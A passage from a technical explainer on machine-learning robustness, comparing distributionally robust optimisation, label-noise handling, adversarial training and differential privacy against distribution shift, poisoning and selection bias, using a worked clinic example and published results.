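The clinic can detect a change in how common the marker is without waiting for any diagnoses, but it needs them to detect a change in how the marker relates to the diagnosis. After the new treatment, 20% of patients still carry the marker, so the inputs look the same as before, even though the number of mistakes rises by half.

A visible change may also be harmless. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, built a detector for tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables. Such a model takes a new table's labelled rows as context and predicts the other rows without further training. The detector briefly retrains part of the model to stay correct on some labelled rows while contradicting its original predictions on the unlabelled ones. If the unlabelled rows resemble the labelled ones, these goals conflict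 and the loss on the labelled rows stays high, so an unusually low loss triggers an alarm.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the detector on 14 shifts, seven of which were harmful, cutting accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. With the better of two foundation models for each dataset, it caught at least 99% of the shifted batches in six of the harmful cases and 71% in the seventh. But it raised false alarms on more than 90% of batches in two of the harmless cases. These figures somewhat overstate the detector's performance, because the researchers chose the learning rate for each dataset using known shifted data.

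The detector raises false alarms because it responds to any shift in the inputs, but a shift of this kind lowers accuracy only if it makes the inputs that the model gets wrong more common. Nguyen and colleagues define the detector's scope to exclude changes in how the outcome depends on the features.

### Which kind of change dominates

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured changes in the features and changes in the outcome given the features, using five datasets drawn from the US census and traffic records. They compared predictions for the kinds of people or trips found in both places, where any remaining difference must come from the outcome given the features. Changes in the outcome given the features were the main cause in at least 80% of the 169 pairs of places where accuracy fell by more than 8 points.

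| Prediction task and shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to the outcome given the features |
|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

The last row is the exception. Of the natural shifts they studied, only those over time came mainly from changes in the features.

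A likely reason for the other results is that tabular datasets leave out relevant variables. When Liu and colleagues added a feature for how well people speak English, the fall in accuracy between California and Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Much of the apparent change in what the features meant was a change in how often their values occurred. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, show that a single unrecorded cause can change the features, the outcomes and the link between them at once. They give the example of food stamps, for which each US state has its own eligibility rules, so the same household details can mean different things in different states.

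The finding may not extend to images. A photograph usually contains most of what someone needs to label it, so Liu and colleagues expect its correct label to vary less from place to place. They also selected pairs with large falls in accuracy, and milder shifts could have a different mix of causes.

### What natural shift does to current models

WILDS, a collection of datasets published in 2020, made natural distribution shift a standard test. It included tumour slides from different hospitals and online comments about different groups of people. The models originally tested on it are now old, but some of the datasets are still in use.

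Nguyen and colleagues included two of them when they tested TabPFN v2.5 and TabICL v2, two leading tabular foundation models. For images and text, a separate pretrained network first turned each item into a row of numbers. Accuracy fell by 8.9 points on the tumour slides, 7.4 on the comments and 15.6 on heart disease records, but rose by 9.4 points on census incomes, so an unfamiliar population can be easier to predict. A version of TabPFN designed to cope with gradual change was, on average, 1.4 points less accurate on the shifted data than the ordinary version.

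In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine such models on three shifts. ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, fell by 0.003 to 0.060. The largest falls occurred when models predicted high blood lead levels in children from households at a different level of poverty from those in the training data. The models that did best on familiar data also tended to do best under shift. Loza and colleagues state that every model got worse under shift, but they also report a few small improvements, so the smallest falls are best read as no clear change.

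ROC-AUC can stay the same even when distribution shift makes a model worse in a way that matters to the clinic. In the later year, when the illness is twice as common, ROC-AUC stays at 0.83 because ill patients are still just as likely to carry the marker. But the model estimates a carrier's risk at 60% when the true figure is 79%.

The clearest sign of progress is in pathology. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and a model can learn those differences along with the disease. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. Its robustness index measures how much a model groups images by biology rather than by hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an evaluation in which 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves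 robustness and downstream performance* (2026), further training raised the average index of every model tested by between 0.048 and 0.366, to around 0.9. However, the index doesn't measure how often a model's diagnoses are wrong.

Pathologists know what causes this shift and can train models against it. Results are poorer where the causes are less clear. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) cites a study in which several leading methods failed to improve predictions of death across US hospitals.

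### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation needs no data from the new setting. The designer chooses a set 𝒬 of distributions that the model might meet, then minimises the loss on the worst of them:

min over θ of [ max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q ℓ(f(x), y) ]

Here E_Q is an average over the distribution Q, and the inner maximum is the imaginary adversary's choice of Q. The method's behaviour depends almost entirely on 𝒬, and the table shows the three main types of 𝒬.

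| Set | What the adversary can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Named groups | Each group's share of the population | Features and outcomes within each group |
| Reweighted records | How much each record counts | The records themselves |
| Moved records | The features, by a limited distance | Usually the labels |

If the adversary can mix named groups in any proportions, the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. Training then minimises that group's loss. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu and colleagues use a milder version that limits how far the proportions can move. For one common measure of that movement and a small enough limit δ, the worst-case loss is

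R + √δ × √(Σ p_z (R_z − R)²)

R is the ordinary loss, p_z is the share of group z and R_z is the loss on that group. The second term is large when the model does much better on some groups than on others. The clinic's error rate is 40% for carriers and 5% for everyone else, or 12% overall. With δ = 0.5, the worst-case error rate is 21.9%, which is the rate when 48% of patients are carriers.

Records can be reweighted without defining groups. If no record can count for more than 1/α times its usual weight, the worst-case loss is the average over the share α of records with the highest loss, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR). With α = 0.1, training uses only the worst tenth of the records. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, show why this can protect groups that nobody has identified. If every group makes up at least a tenth of the population, no group's average loss can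 exceed the average over the worst tenth.

The usual measure for moved records is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which records must move to turn one distribution into another. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, use the result that, for many linear models, the worst-case problem under this distance becomes ordinary training with a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty helps because a model with small coefficients changes its output only slightly when its inputs move.

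### Adversarial training as a special case

Adversarial training also moves records, but it limits each move separately. Let 𝒬 contain every distribution that results from moving each input x to some x + δ(x), where δ(x) is no longer than ε and the label stays the same. One patient's move doesn't restrict another's, so the adversary can choose the worst move for each patient in turn:

max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q ℓ(f(x), y) = E_P [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

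The right-hand side is the loss that adversarial training minimises, with P as the training distribution.

A Wasserstein limit instead restricts the average distance that inputs move, so the adversary can leave most inputs alone and move a few a long way. At the clinic, an attacker who could lower each blood reading by at most 1 unit could hide 180 ill carriers. An attacker limited to an average change of 1 unit over all 10,000 patients could lower the readings of all 1,200 ill carriers by 8 units each.

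Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, prove a guarantee for such average limits. If a model adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each input before classifying it, a shift with an average length of ε can't lower its expected accuracy by more than

erf(ε / (2√2 σ))

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1 as ε grows. A shift a tenth as large as σ costs at most 4 percentage points, and one as large as σ costs at most 38. The guarantee covers attacks as well as natural changes in the inputs, but it assumes that the labels stay the same. A new treatment that changes which patients fall ill is therefore outside its scope.

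### Adapting with unlabelled data

If the clinic already has unlabelled records from the new setting, it can adapt to the change that happened instead of training for the worst case. Under covariate shift, it can use importance weighting to make its training records resemble the new ones. Under label shift, it can use the new inputs to estimate how common the illness has become. In the later year, 30.5% of patients carry the marker. If 75% of ill patients and 9.5% of well ones still carry it, then 32% of patients must be ill. The clinic can then raise its estimate of a carrier's risk from 60% to 79% before it has any new diagnoses.

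Test-time adaptation repeats such updates while the model is in use. ATLAS, a method in Sugiyama's 2024 talk, runs several learners that update at different speeds and takes a weighted average of their outputs. Slow learners suit gradual change and fast ones suit abrupt change. In theory, the combination's error is of the same order as that of a single learner with its speed matched to the shift in advance. Another approach, domain matching, trains a network to represent old and new inputs in the same way.

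These methods can make a model worse if their assumptions are wrong. If the extra carriers came from a new district rather than an outbreak, their risk would still be 60%, and updating it to 79% would be a mistake. The preventive treatment would not change the share of carriers, so neither correction would have any effect.

A few new labels can settle such questions. If the clinic diagnosed 100 carriers after the treatment, about 30 would be ill, with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, enough to show that the risk had dropped below 50%. Liu and colleagues likewise conclude that a small labelled sample from the new setting "goes a long way".

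### The case for one general method

Since distributionally robust optimisation can represent both natural shift and attacks on inputs, it might seem that a single worst-case method could cover every threat. The argument has three premises:

1. Every threat is a gap between the training distribution and the one that counts.
2. A designer can draw a set that contains the distribution that counts.
3. The model that is best for the worst member of the set is good for the actual one.

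The first premise holds under the broadest definition of distribution shift, but it leaves out when the gap arose. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) distinguishes the cases by who moves first. The designer moves first if the population changes or someone alters the inputs after training, and so has to prepare for changes that haven't happened yet. When the training labels are wrong or someone has poisoned the training data, the adversary has already moved, and the data may contain traces that help to undo the damage.

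These two situations call for opposite treatment of records with large losses. Worst-case training gives them more weight, as *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) explains, whereas methods for corrupted data usually give them less. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that training for the best distribution in the set, instead of the worst, reproduces many of the classic methods for handling outliers. The formula can stay the same except that a minimum over the set replaces the maximum.

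Making the set very large easily satisfies the second premise, but it can also make the set useless. If the adversary can replace 1% of the population with anything and the loss has no upper limit, the worst-case loss is infinite for every model, as *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) points out. Training then can't use the worst-case loss to choose between models. The designer therefore has to restrict the set, and each restriction excludes some possible changes to the data. Reweighting can't add carriers if none of them consented to the use of their records, and moving inputs while keeping labels fixed can't represent a wrong diagnosis.

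The training data also don't show how large the set should be. Hu and colleagues suggest choosing its size by weighing ordinary accuracy against sensitivity to shift. This is a sensible way to express a preference between the two, but it doesn't predict how far the population will shift.

The third premise fails even when the first two hold. If the adversary can count any of the clinic's records up to twice, the shifts it can produce include the effect of the preventive treatment, which is equivalent to counting each ill carrier 0.5 times and each well carrier 1.75 times. The worst-case loss is then the error rate in the worst half of the records, which contains all the mistakes. It is 1,200 out of 5,000 (24%) if the clinic refers carriers and 1,600 out of 5,000 (32%) if it refers nobody. Worst-case training therefore produces the same rule as ordinary training, which is to refer carriers.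 After the treatment, that rule is wrong for 18% of patients, while referring nobody would be wrong for only 10%. The guarantee holds, because 18% is below 24%, but the rule is far from the best available.

Hu and colleagues prove that this happens in general when the adversary can reweight records freely within a limit. With 0-1 loss, every mistake counts equally, so the adversary gives the mistakes more weight. The model with the fewest mistakes on the training distribution therefore also has the lowest worst-case loss. The exception is when the worst-case loss reaches 100%, because the method can't distinguish between models that reach it. If the clinic looked only at its worst tenth, both rules would have a loss of 100%.

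Designers usually train with a smoother loss, such as cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the worst-case solution can still make the same decisions as the best ordinary classifier. For limited data and models with a single numerical output, they prove that any stationary point of the worst-case problem (a point where small parameter changes bring no first-order improvement) is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to large errors. In a 2020 talk, co-author Sugiyama described the basic worst-case approach as "proved to be non-robust for classification".

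The proof does not apply when the groups are specified, because the adversary can no longer pick out individual mistakes. The table shows error rates from Hu and colleagues' experiments with linear models. Each cell gives the error rate without a shift, followed by the rate after the worst allowed change in class proportions.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Free reweighting | Named groups |
|---|---|---|---|
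| Census incomes | 15.3% / 30.4% | 15.4% / 30.4% | 18.7% / 19.1% |
| Blood donation | 22.4% / 62.3% | 26.7% / 53.5% | 33.4% / 36.7% |
| Letters | 14.3% / 36.6% | 15.2% / 34.7% | 19.3% / 22.5% |
| Satellite images | 25.2% / 39.5% | 30.8% / 47.9% | 32.2% / 39.6% |

On the first three datasets, specifying the groups gave much better protection under shift but lowered performance by 3 to 11 percentage points without it. On satellite images, it lowered performance without shift and gave no better protection under it. The test also favoured the method, because the shift was exactly the kind the models had been trained to handle.

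Natural shifts seldom match the chosen set so well. Liu and colleagues found that worst-case methods were sensitive to their settings and varied widely in performance. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) cites similar evidence from images and text, where many robust methods did no better than ordinary training. Reddy and colleagues simulated a case in which an outcome rose with a feature inside every group, but an unrecorded cause made it fall with that feature across the pooled data. Models trained for the worst group learned the wrong direction, as did models trained in the ordinary way.

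### When the hardest records are wrong

Worst-case training can do much more harm when some labels are wrong. Suppose the clinic adopts a new blood test that separates ill patients from well ones perfectly, but clerks enter 1,000 of the 10,000 diagnoses wrongly. A model that is right about every patient has a high loss on those 1,000 records and a low loss on the other 9,000. The worst tenth consists entirely of wrongly labelled records, so training on that tenth ignores every correct record.

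If the errors are equally common among ill and well patients, ordinary training teaches the model to give each patient's true condition a probability of 90%, so every decision is correct. But the average cross-entropy loss on the tenth of patients with the highest loss is then 2.30. That average reaches its minimum of 0.69 when the model gives every patient a 50% risk, and its predictions then ignore the result of a perfect test.

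Zhai and colleagues found that outliers harmed worst-case training on real data too. Their repair, called DORO, discards the most extreme losses before it looks for the worst case. In each round of training, it works as follows:

1. Compute the loss of every record in a batch.
2. Set aside the share ε with the largest losses.
3. Find the worst-case loss among the remaining records, for example the average over their worst tenth.
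4. Update the model to reduce that loss.

With ε = 10%, this would remove all 1,000 of the clerks' errors as long as the model was otherwise right. With ε = 5%, 500 errors would remain and make up more than half of the new worst tenth.

The table shows accuracy for the group on which each method did worst. The tasks were to predict reoffending, recognise blond hair in photographs and identify abusive comments.

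| Dataset | Ordinary training | Worst share (CVaR) | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA (photographs) | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments (comments) | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

The gain on photographs is large, although worst-case training without DORO cut average accuracy on them from 95.0% to 82.8%. The gain also shows that worst-case training can be useful in some real networks despite Hu and colleagues' theorems, because a steeper loss can still change what a limited model learns. On the comments, the confidence intervals for ordinary training and DORO overlap.

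Like co-teaching, DORO can discard correct records that look like errors, and it then cannot protect the people those records describe. In the clinic's original file, the 400 ill patients without the marker have the largest losses because the model gives them a 5% risk. With ε = 4%, DORO would discard exactly those 400 correct records, and the model would learn that patients without the marker are never ill.

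The settings are also hard to choose. In one test on the photographs, the best ε was 0.5%, and larger values eventually lowered both average and worst-group accuracy. Zhai and colleagues chose their final models using validation data with group labels. They also tried choosing without those labels, but no approach worked well. This weakens the main reason to use the method, which is that it can protect groups nobody has identified.

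Li and colleagues instead treat the two problems separately. They assume that an adversary has replaced a share ε of the training records, and that the clean population may then shift by a limited Wasserstein distance. Their algorithm estimates the averages it needs in a way that resists the false records, then solves the worst-case problem for the later shift. The error in the worst-case loss grows in proportion to √ε. This is the closest of these methods to a general defence, but the proof covers only linear-type models with certain losses. The designer must also set one limit for the corruption that has already happened and another for the later shift.

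## How each defence performs against the other threats

The clinic's file could have several problems at once. Some patients may have refused consent, some diagnoses may be wrong, and someone may later alter the blood readings that the model receives. A defence against one problem can reduce the others, make them worse or have no effect on them.

In the table, "helps" assumes that the defence's conditions hold, such as known error rates for label-noise correction or an instrument for a selection model. "Depends" means the defence can help or harm. A dagger (†) marks verdicts supported by an experiment or a proof. The rest are inferences from how the defence works, so an experiment could overturn them.

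| Defence | Selection on observables | Selection on unobservables | Random label noise | Input perturbation | Poisoning | Natural shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Helps† | Depends† | Harms | No effect | No effect | Depends† |
| Selection models | No effect | Helps† | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Label-noise correction | No effect | No effect | Helps† | Depends | No effect | Depends |
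| Small-loss selection | Harms | Harms | Helps† | Depends | Harms† | Harms |
| Adversarial training | Depends† | No effect | Depends† | Helps† | Depends | Depends† |
| Randomised smoothing | No effect | No effect | No effect | Helps† | No effect | Depends† |
| Distributionally robust optimisation | Depends† | Depends | Harms† | Depends† | Depends | Helps† |
| Poisoning filters | Harms | Harms | Depends | No effect | Helps | Harms |
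| Differential privacy | Harms† | Harms | Depends | No effect | Helps† | Harms |

Distributionally robust optimisation is mostly marked "depends" in the table because its effect depends on the set of distributions the designer chooses. Most of the harm in the table comes from small-loss selection, poisoning filters and differential privacy, all of which limit the influence of unusual records.

### Whether to trust an unusual record

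An unusual record may be wrong, or it may describe someone from an under-represented group. Small-loss selection and poisoning filters discard such records, while importance weighting and worst-case training give them more weight.

Only 400 of the clinic's 8,000 patients without the marker are ill, so a record labelled "ill" for one of these patients is the most surprising kind. The table shows how much the clinic should trust such a record if a given share of all labels flip at random.

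| Labels flipped | Correct "ill" records | Wrong "ill" records | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 396 | 76 | 84% |
| 5% | 380 | 380 | 50% |
| 20% | 320 | 1,520 | 17% |

If 5% of the group is ill, a record of illness is equally likely to be right or wrong when the error rate is also 5%. The record is probably right if the error rate is lower and probably wrong if it is higher. The rarer the outcome, the fewer errors it takes to make a true case look like a mistake. A high loss alone can't show whether the record is wrong, so the designer needs a separate estimate of the error rate, for example from re-examining some patients.

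### Discarding the people who are left

Small-loss selection can make privacy-driven selection worse. Suppose every diagnosis is correct, but only 40% of ill patients consent, compared with 80% of well ones. The file then holds 640 of the 1,600 ill patients, and the model estimates a carrier's risk at 42.9%. If the clinic wrongly suspects label noise and drops the 5% of records with the largest losses, it removes 368 records, all from ill patients, and only 272 ill patients remain. A carrier's estimated risk falls to 30%, and everyone else's falls to zero.

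Filters that look for unusual features have a similar effect. If only 1% of carriers consent, the file contains 20 carriers, who make up 0.3% of its records. A filter that removed the rarest 1% of records would remove every carrier, and importance weighting could not restore them.

Importance weighting has the opposite weakness, because it magnifies label errors in heavily weighted records. In the same file, each carrier has a weight of 100. If the doctors recorded two of the 12 ill carriers as healthy, the weighted estimate of how many patients are ill would fall from 16% to 14%. The unweighted estimate would hardly change, but at about 5% it is much further from the truth, so weighting is still the better choice.

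If every label is equally likely to be wrong, weighting doesn't change the expected share of wrong labels, only how much that share varies by chance. The expected share rises when doctors misdiagnose the under-represented group more often. If 20% of carriers' labels and 5% of non-carriers' labels are wrong, wrong labels make up about 5% of the file but carry 8% of the total weight.

Poisoning also takes fewer false records when people are missing from the data. An attacker needed 401 false records of healthy carriers to push the carriers' apparent risk below 50% when the data was complete, but five would be enough if the file held only 20 carriers.

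### How wrong labels help an attacker

A large network can memorise wrong labels and still do well on ordinary test data, which researchers call benign overfitting. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) show in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that this memorisation makes the network more vulnerable to adversarial perturbation. If a network has memorised the label "cat" for a picture of a dog, an attacker can alter similar pictures of dogs to be closer to that picture, so that the network labels them "cat" too.

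When a network fits wrong labels, more training data can make it easier to attack. Suppose 1% of labels are wrong and an attacker can move an input anywhere within a region of similar inputs. If the region contains 100 training records, the chance that at least one is mislabelled is 63%. With 500 records, it is 99%. In experiments on handwritten digits, Sanyal and colleagues found that networks that fitted all their training labels became easier to attack as label noise increased.

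Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, prove a general version for two classes. Take a region that contains a share μ of all inputs, and let N be the number of balls needed to cover it, each with a radius of half the attacker's budget. If a share η of labels flip at random, and the number of training records is at least

(8N/(μη)) × log(2N/δ)

then, with probability 1 − δ, an attacker can fool any classifier that fits every record on at least μ/4 of inputs.

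The theorem doesn't explain the effect seen in practice, because the number of samples it requires, N, grows exponentially with the number of features. By Paleka and Sanyal's rough calculation, it would take about 10^784 handwritten digits to guarantee an effect that had already appeared in experiments with 50,000. They also construct a case in which a classifier can fit a very large noisy dataset and still resist attacks. They therefore suspect that the structure of real data and the kinds of solution that networks tend to learn account for the rest of the effect.

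They also prove that random flips do almost as much damage of this kind as labels chosen by an attacker, given slightly more data and a slightly larger budget. At the clinic, by contrast, 201 chosen changes stopped referrals but 2,000 random flips did not, because the clinic's model averages over all carriers instead of fitting each record separately. In their experiments, mistakes by human labellers did less harm than random flips at the same rate, so tests with artificial noise may overstate the danger.

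Label-noise methods should make adversarial attacks harder if they stop a network from memorising wrong labels. Forward correction often fails to prevent this memorisation in large networks, even with the exact transition matrix. Sanyal and colleagues found that networks remained vulnerable even without wrong labels, partly because ordinary training favours simple boundaries between classes. Training on finer labels, such as subclasses instead of broad classes, improved accuracy under attack.

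Memorised errors can also make a model worse under natural shift. Models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on unfamiliar data too. Sanyal and Țifrea explain in their tutorial *Building trustworthy ML* that this relationship can break down when a model fits random label noise and the data contain many irrelevant features. A linear model then gives some weight to the irrelevant features, so a shift that changes only those features can alter its predictions. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) is about this breakdown.

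### Adversarial training on naturally shifted images

Adversarial training, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes, can improve accuracy on some natural changes in images and reduce it on others. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested it on CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of image damage at five levels of severity. Average accuracy improved, with large gains on blur and noise, but the network did much worse on fog and changes in contrast. With the most severe contrast change, it scored 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network.

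Ford and colleagues give a geometric reason for the gains on noise. If a linear model misclassifies a share μ of copies of an image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, its nearest error lies at a distance of

−σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

For σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, that distance is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is about 5.5 away from the original, more than 20 times as far. An error rate of only 1% on noisy copies therefore implies that an attacker can find an error very close to the original. Real networks roughly followed this formula, so moving the nearest error further away usually also reduces errors on noisy images. The argument doesn't extend to fog, which changes an image systematically.

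Later results on larger images are less favourable. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary and adversarial training on ImageNet and seven variants of it.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.6% | 76.9% |
| ImageNet with revised labels | 87.3% | 83.9% |
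| Newly collected photographs | 71.4% | 64.8% |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult | 28.0% | 12.4% |
| Noise, blur and other damage | 64.5% | 55.4% |
| Art and other renditions | 47.9% | 55.8% |
| Sketches | 34.4% | 40.1% |
| Shape of one object, texture of another | 30.5% | 59.5% |
| Average | 55.8% | 56.1% |

The averages are almost equal, despite a gain of 29 percentage points on images with misleading textures and a loss of nearly 16 on difficult photographs. Adversarial training seems to make networks rely more on shape, which helps when colour or texture changes. It worsened results on damaged photographs, unlike in the CIFAR-10 test. Croce and colleagues note that gains on such images require choosing the training attack carefully.

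### When the background gives the answer away

Networks often rely on spurious features, which correlate with the label in the training data but don't determine it, such as the background in a photo of a bird. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows that adversarial training can increase this reliance, because spreading a decision over more features makes each one less useful to an attacker.

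Suppose a linear model puts a weight of 1 on a bird's shape. An attacker with budget ε can shift the score by ε. If the background carries nearly the same information, the model can instead put a weight of 0.5 on each. The attacker's largest shift then depends on the type of budget:

- 0.5ε with an ℓ1 budget
- about 0.71ε with an ℓ2 budget
- ε with an ℓ∞ budget

Training against ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks encourages the model to use the background. Training against ℓ∞ attacks does so only when the background varies on a larger scale than the shape. The model then needs only a small weight on the background, so an attacker gains less by changing it.

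Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained networks, ten for each of the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. On damaged images, where the background still matches the object, accuracy fell roughly in line with accuracy on ordinary images. It fell further on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and places. When the researchers gave objects random backgrounds instead of backgrounds from the same class, one ℓ2-trained network lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary network of the same design.

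A spurious feature can improve accuracy under attack. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 images that were tinted to hint at the class resisted attacks better when the hints were stronger, as long as the test images had the same tints. A designer who looked only at accuracy under attack could mistake reliance on the tint for progress.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, find exceptions to this trade-off in a linear model with one feature that always indicates the label and one that usually does. ℓ2 perturbations generally made the model worse when the second feature stopped being reliable. ℓ∞ perturbations could improve it if the second feature had been only moderately reliable in training, or if the first separated the classes more clearly.

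To see the effect of separation, suppose the two classes average +2 and −2 on the reliable feature, and +1 and −1 on the spurious one. An ℓ∞ attack of 0.5 shrinks the difference between the classes by a quarter on the reliable feature and by half on the spurious one, so a model trained on the altered data should rely more on the reliable feature. The effect reverses if the spurious feature separates the classes more clearly. Wang and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data, because separation is hard to measure in real images. Their results explain why ℓ∞ training did less harm in the earlier experiments, but a designer can't use them to predict what will happen with a particular dataset.

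### Who loses accuracy

A defence that raises the average error rate only slightly can still raise it sharply for a small group. When the clinic lowered its cut-off from 10 to 9 to resist altered readings, its mistakes on unaltered records rose only from 1,200 to 1,290. But all the extra mistakes were among the 100 patients with readings between 9 and 10, whose error rate rose from 5% to 95%.

Moayeri and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks on Waterbirds, a dataset that places pictures of birds on backgrounds of land or water. The background suits the bird in 95% of the training images but only half of the test images. All ten networks trained against ℓ2 perturbations, but only six of the ten trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, had a larger accuracy gap between matching and mismatched images than ordinary networks did. The researchers retrained only the last layer of each network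 on Waterbirds, so the gap reflects features that the networks had already learned from ImageNet.

Adversarial training can also fail on rare but correctly labelled examples. Sanyal and colleagues inspected the training images whose labels adversarially trained networks failed to predict. Some images were mislabelled, so it was useful that the networks had not memorised them. Others were correctly labelled but unusual for their class. The networks treated both kinds alike, so a rare kind of dog was handled the same way as a cat labelled "dog". Test sets contain similar rare cases, which helps to explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on unperturbed images.

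Unequal consent might increase the accuracy a classifier loses when it is made robust to adversarial perturbation. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) compares the best ordinary classifier with the best robust one in theory. Under certain conditions, the robust classifier loses the least accuracy when the classes are about equally common. If ill patients, already the rarer class, refuse consent more often than well ones, the clinic's training data moves further from that balance.

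Like adversarial training, differential privacy lowers accuracy more for some groups than for others, and most for groups with few records. Using both could therefore reduce accuracy twice for the same people, and an average score would hardly show the loss.

### Private models and altered inputs

Differential privacy limits only the influence of training records, so it offers no guarantee against altered inputs. If the clinic learned its cut-off of 10 with differential privacy, an attacker who lowered readings by up to 1 unit could still hide the same 180 ill carriers.

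A private model may nevertheless appear to resist attacks if clipping and noise during training make its gradients useless to PGD. Ford and colleagues suggest checking for this by measuring accuracy on inputs with added random noise, which takes little computation. Several defences that had only made gradients useless did not improve this accuracy. A private model that resists PGD but shows no improvement on noisy inputs therefore needs testing with attacks that don't use gradients.

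### Combining corrections in the right order

A designer who faces two problems can correct for both, but the order may matter. Suppose 40% of ill carriers and 80% of well carriers consent, and doctors then miss 30% of the illnesses among those who took part. The file contains 336 carriers recorded as ill and 784 recorded as healthy. If the clinic corrects the labels first, it gets 480 ill and 640 well carriers, and weighting these by 2.5 and 1.25 gives the true risk of 60%. If it weights first, the 144 ill carriers recorded as healthy get a weight of 1.25 instead of 2.5, and the estimate after both corrections is 66%.

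If patients hear their diagnosis before they decide whether to consent, consent can depend on the recorded label. When it does, weighting first gives 60%, while correcting the labels first gives 55%. In both cases, the clinic gets the right answer by undoing the most recent distortion first. If consent depends only on the marker, the order makes no difference.

Discarding records is riskier because later steps can't restore them. Suppose 40% of carriers and 80% of other patients consent, and doctors miss 30% of illnesses. Weighting and label correction together recover the true prevalence of 16%, while weighting alone gives 11.2%. Dropping the 5% of records with the largest losses before weighting gives 6%.

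These calculations assume that the clinic knows the rates. Du and Wu (2021), in *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias*, allow for errors in the estimated chances of inclusion by combining weighting with training for the worst-case chances within a limit around the estimates. Their method also penalises differences between men and women in the share who get a favourable prediction.

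They tested it on US and Dutch census records. For the US data, they kept 70% of people with at least ten years of education and 30% of the rest. For the Dutch data, they kept 75% of married people and 25% of unmarried people. Each cell gives accuracy on the test data, followed by the gap between men and women in percentage points.

| Method | US records | Dutch records |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, unbiased sample | 81.3% / 13.7 | 76.7% / 14.0 |
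| Ordinary training, biased sample | 78.8% / 12.3 | 68.2% / 10.1 |
| Fairness limit only | 76.2% / 9.6 | 66.2% / 9.9 |
| Robust reweighting only | 80.5% / 13.3 | 70.4% / 13.9 |
| Combined method | 78.2% / 4.2 | 69.1% / 4.1 |

The fairness limit alone held the gap to 2.3 points on the biased US training data, but the gap grew to 9.6 on the test data. The combined method kept it below 5 and was more accurate than the fairness limit alone. Robust reweighting without a fairness limit was the most accurate method on the biased samples, so adding the limit improved fairness but reduced accuracy somewhat. In both tests, selection depended on a recorded feature. Du and Wu leave selection that depends on the outcome to future work.

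Weighting and outlier removal are harder to combine because weighting gives unusual records more influence, while outlier removal discards them. Sanyal and Țifrea suggest giving extra weight to badly predicted records only if a simple rule can identify them. This would include a group of patients from one district but exclude clerical errors scattered at random through the file. The restriction could separate neglected groups from random noise, but it offers less protection against poisoning, since an attacker's false records may also follow a simple rule.

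### Combining models

Model soups combine networks instead of corrections. Croce and colleagues copy one adversarially trained network several times. They train each copy a little further, for ordinary accuracy or against a different type of attack, and take a weighted average of the networks' parameters. Changing the weights in this average changes what the combined network resists, without further training.

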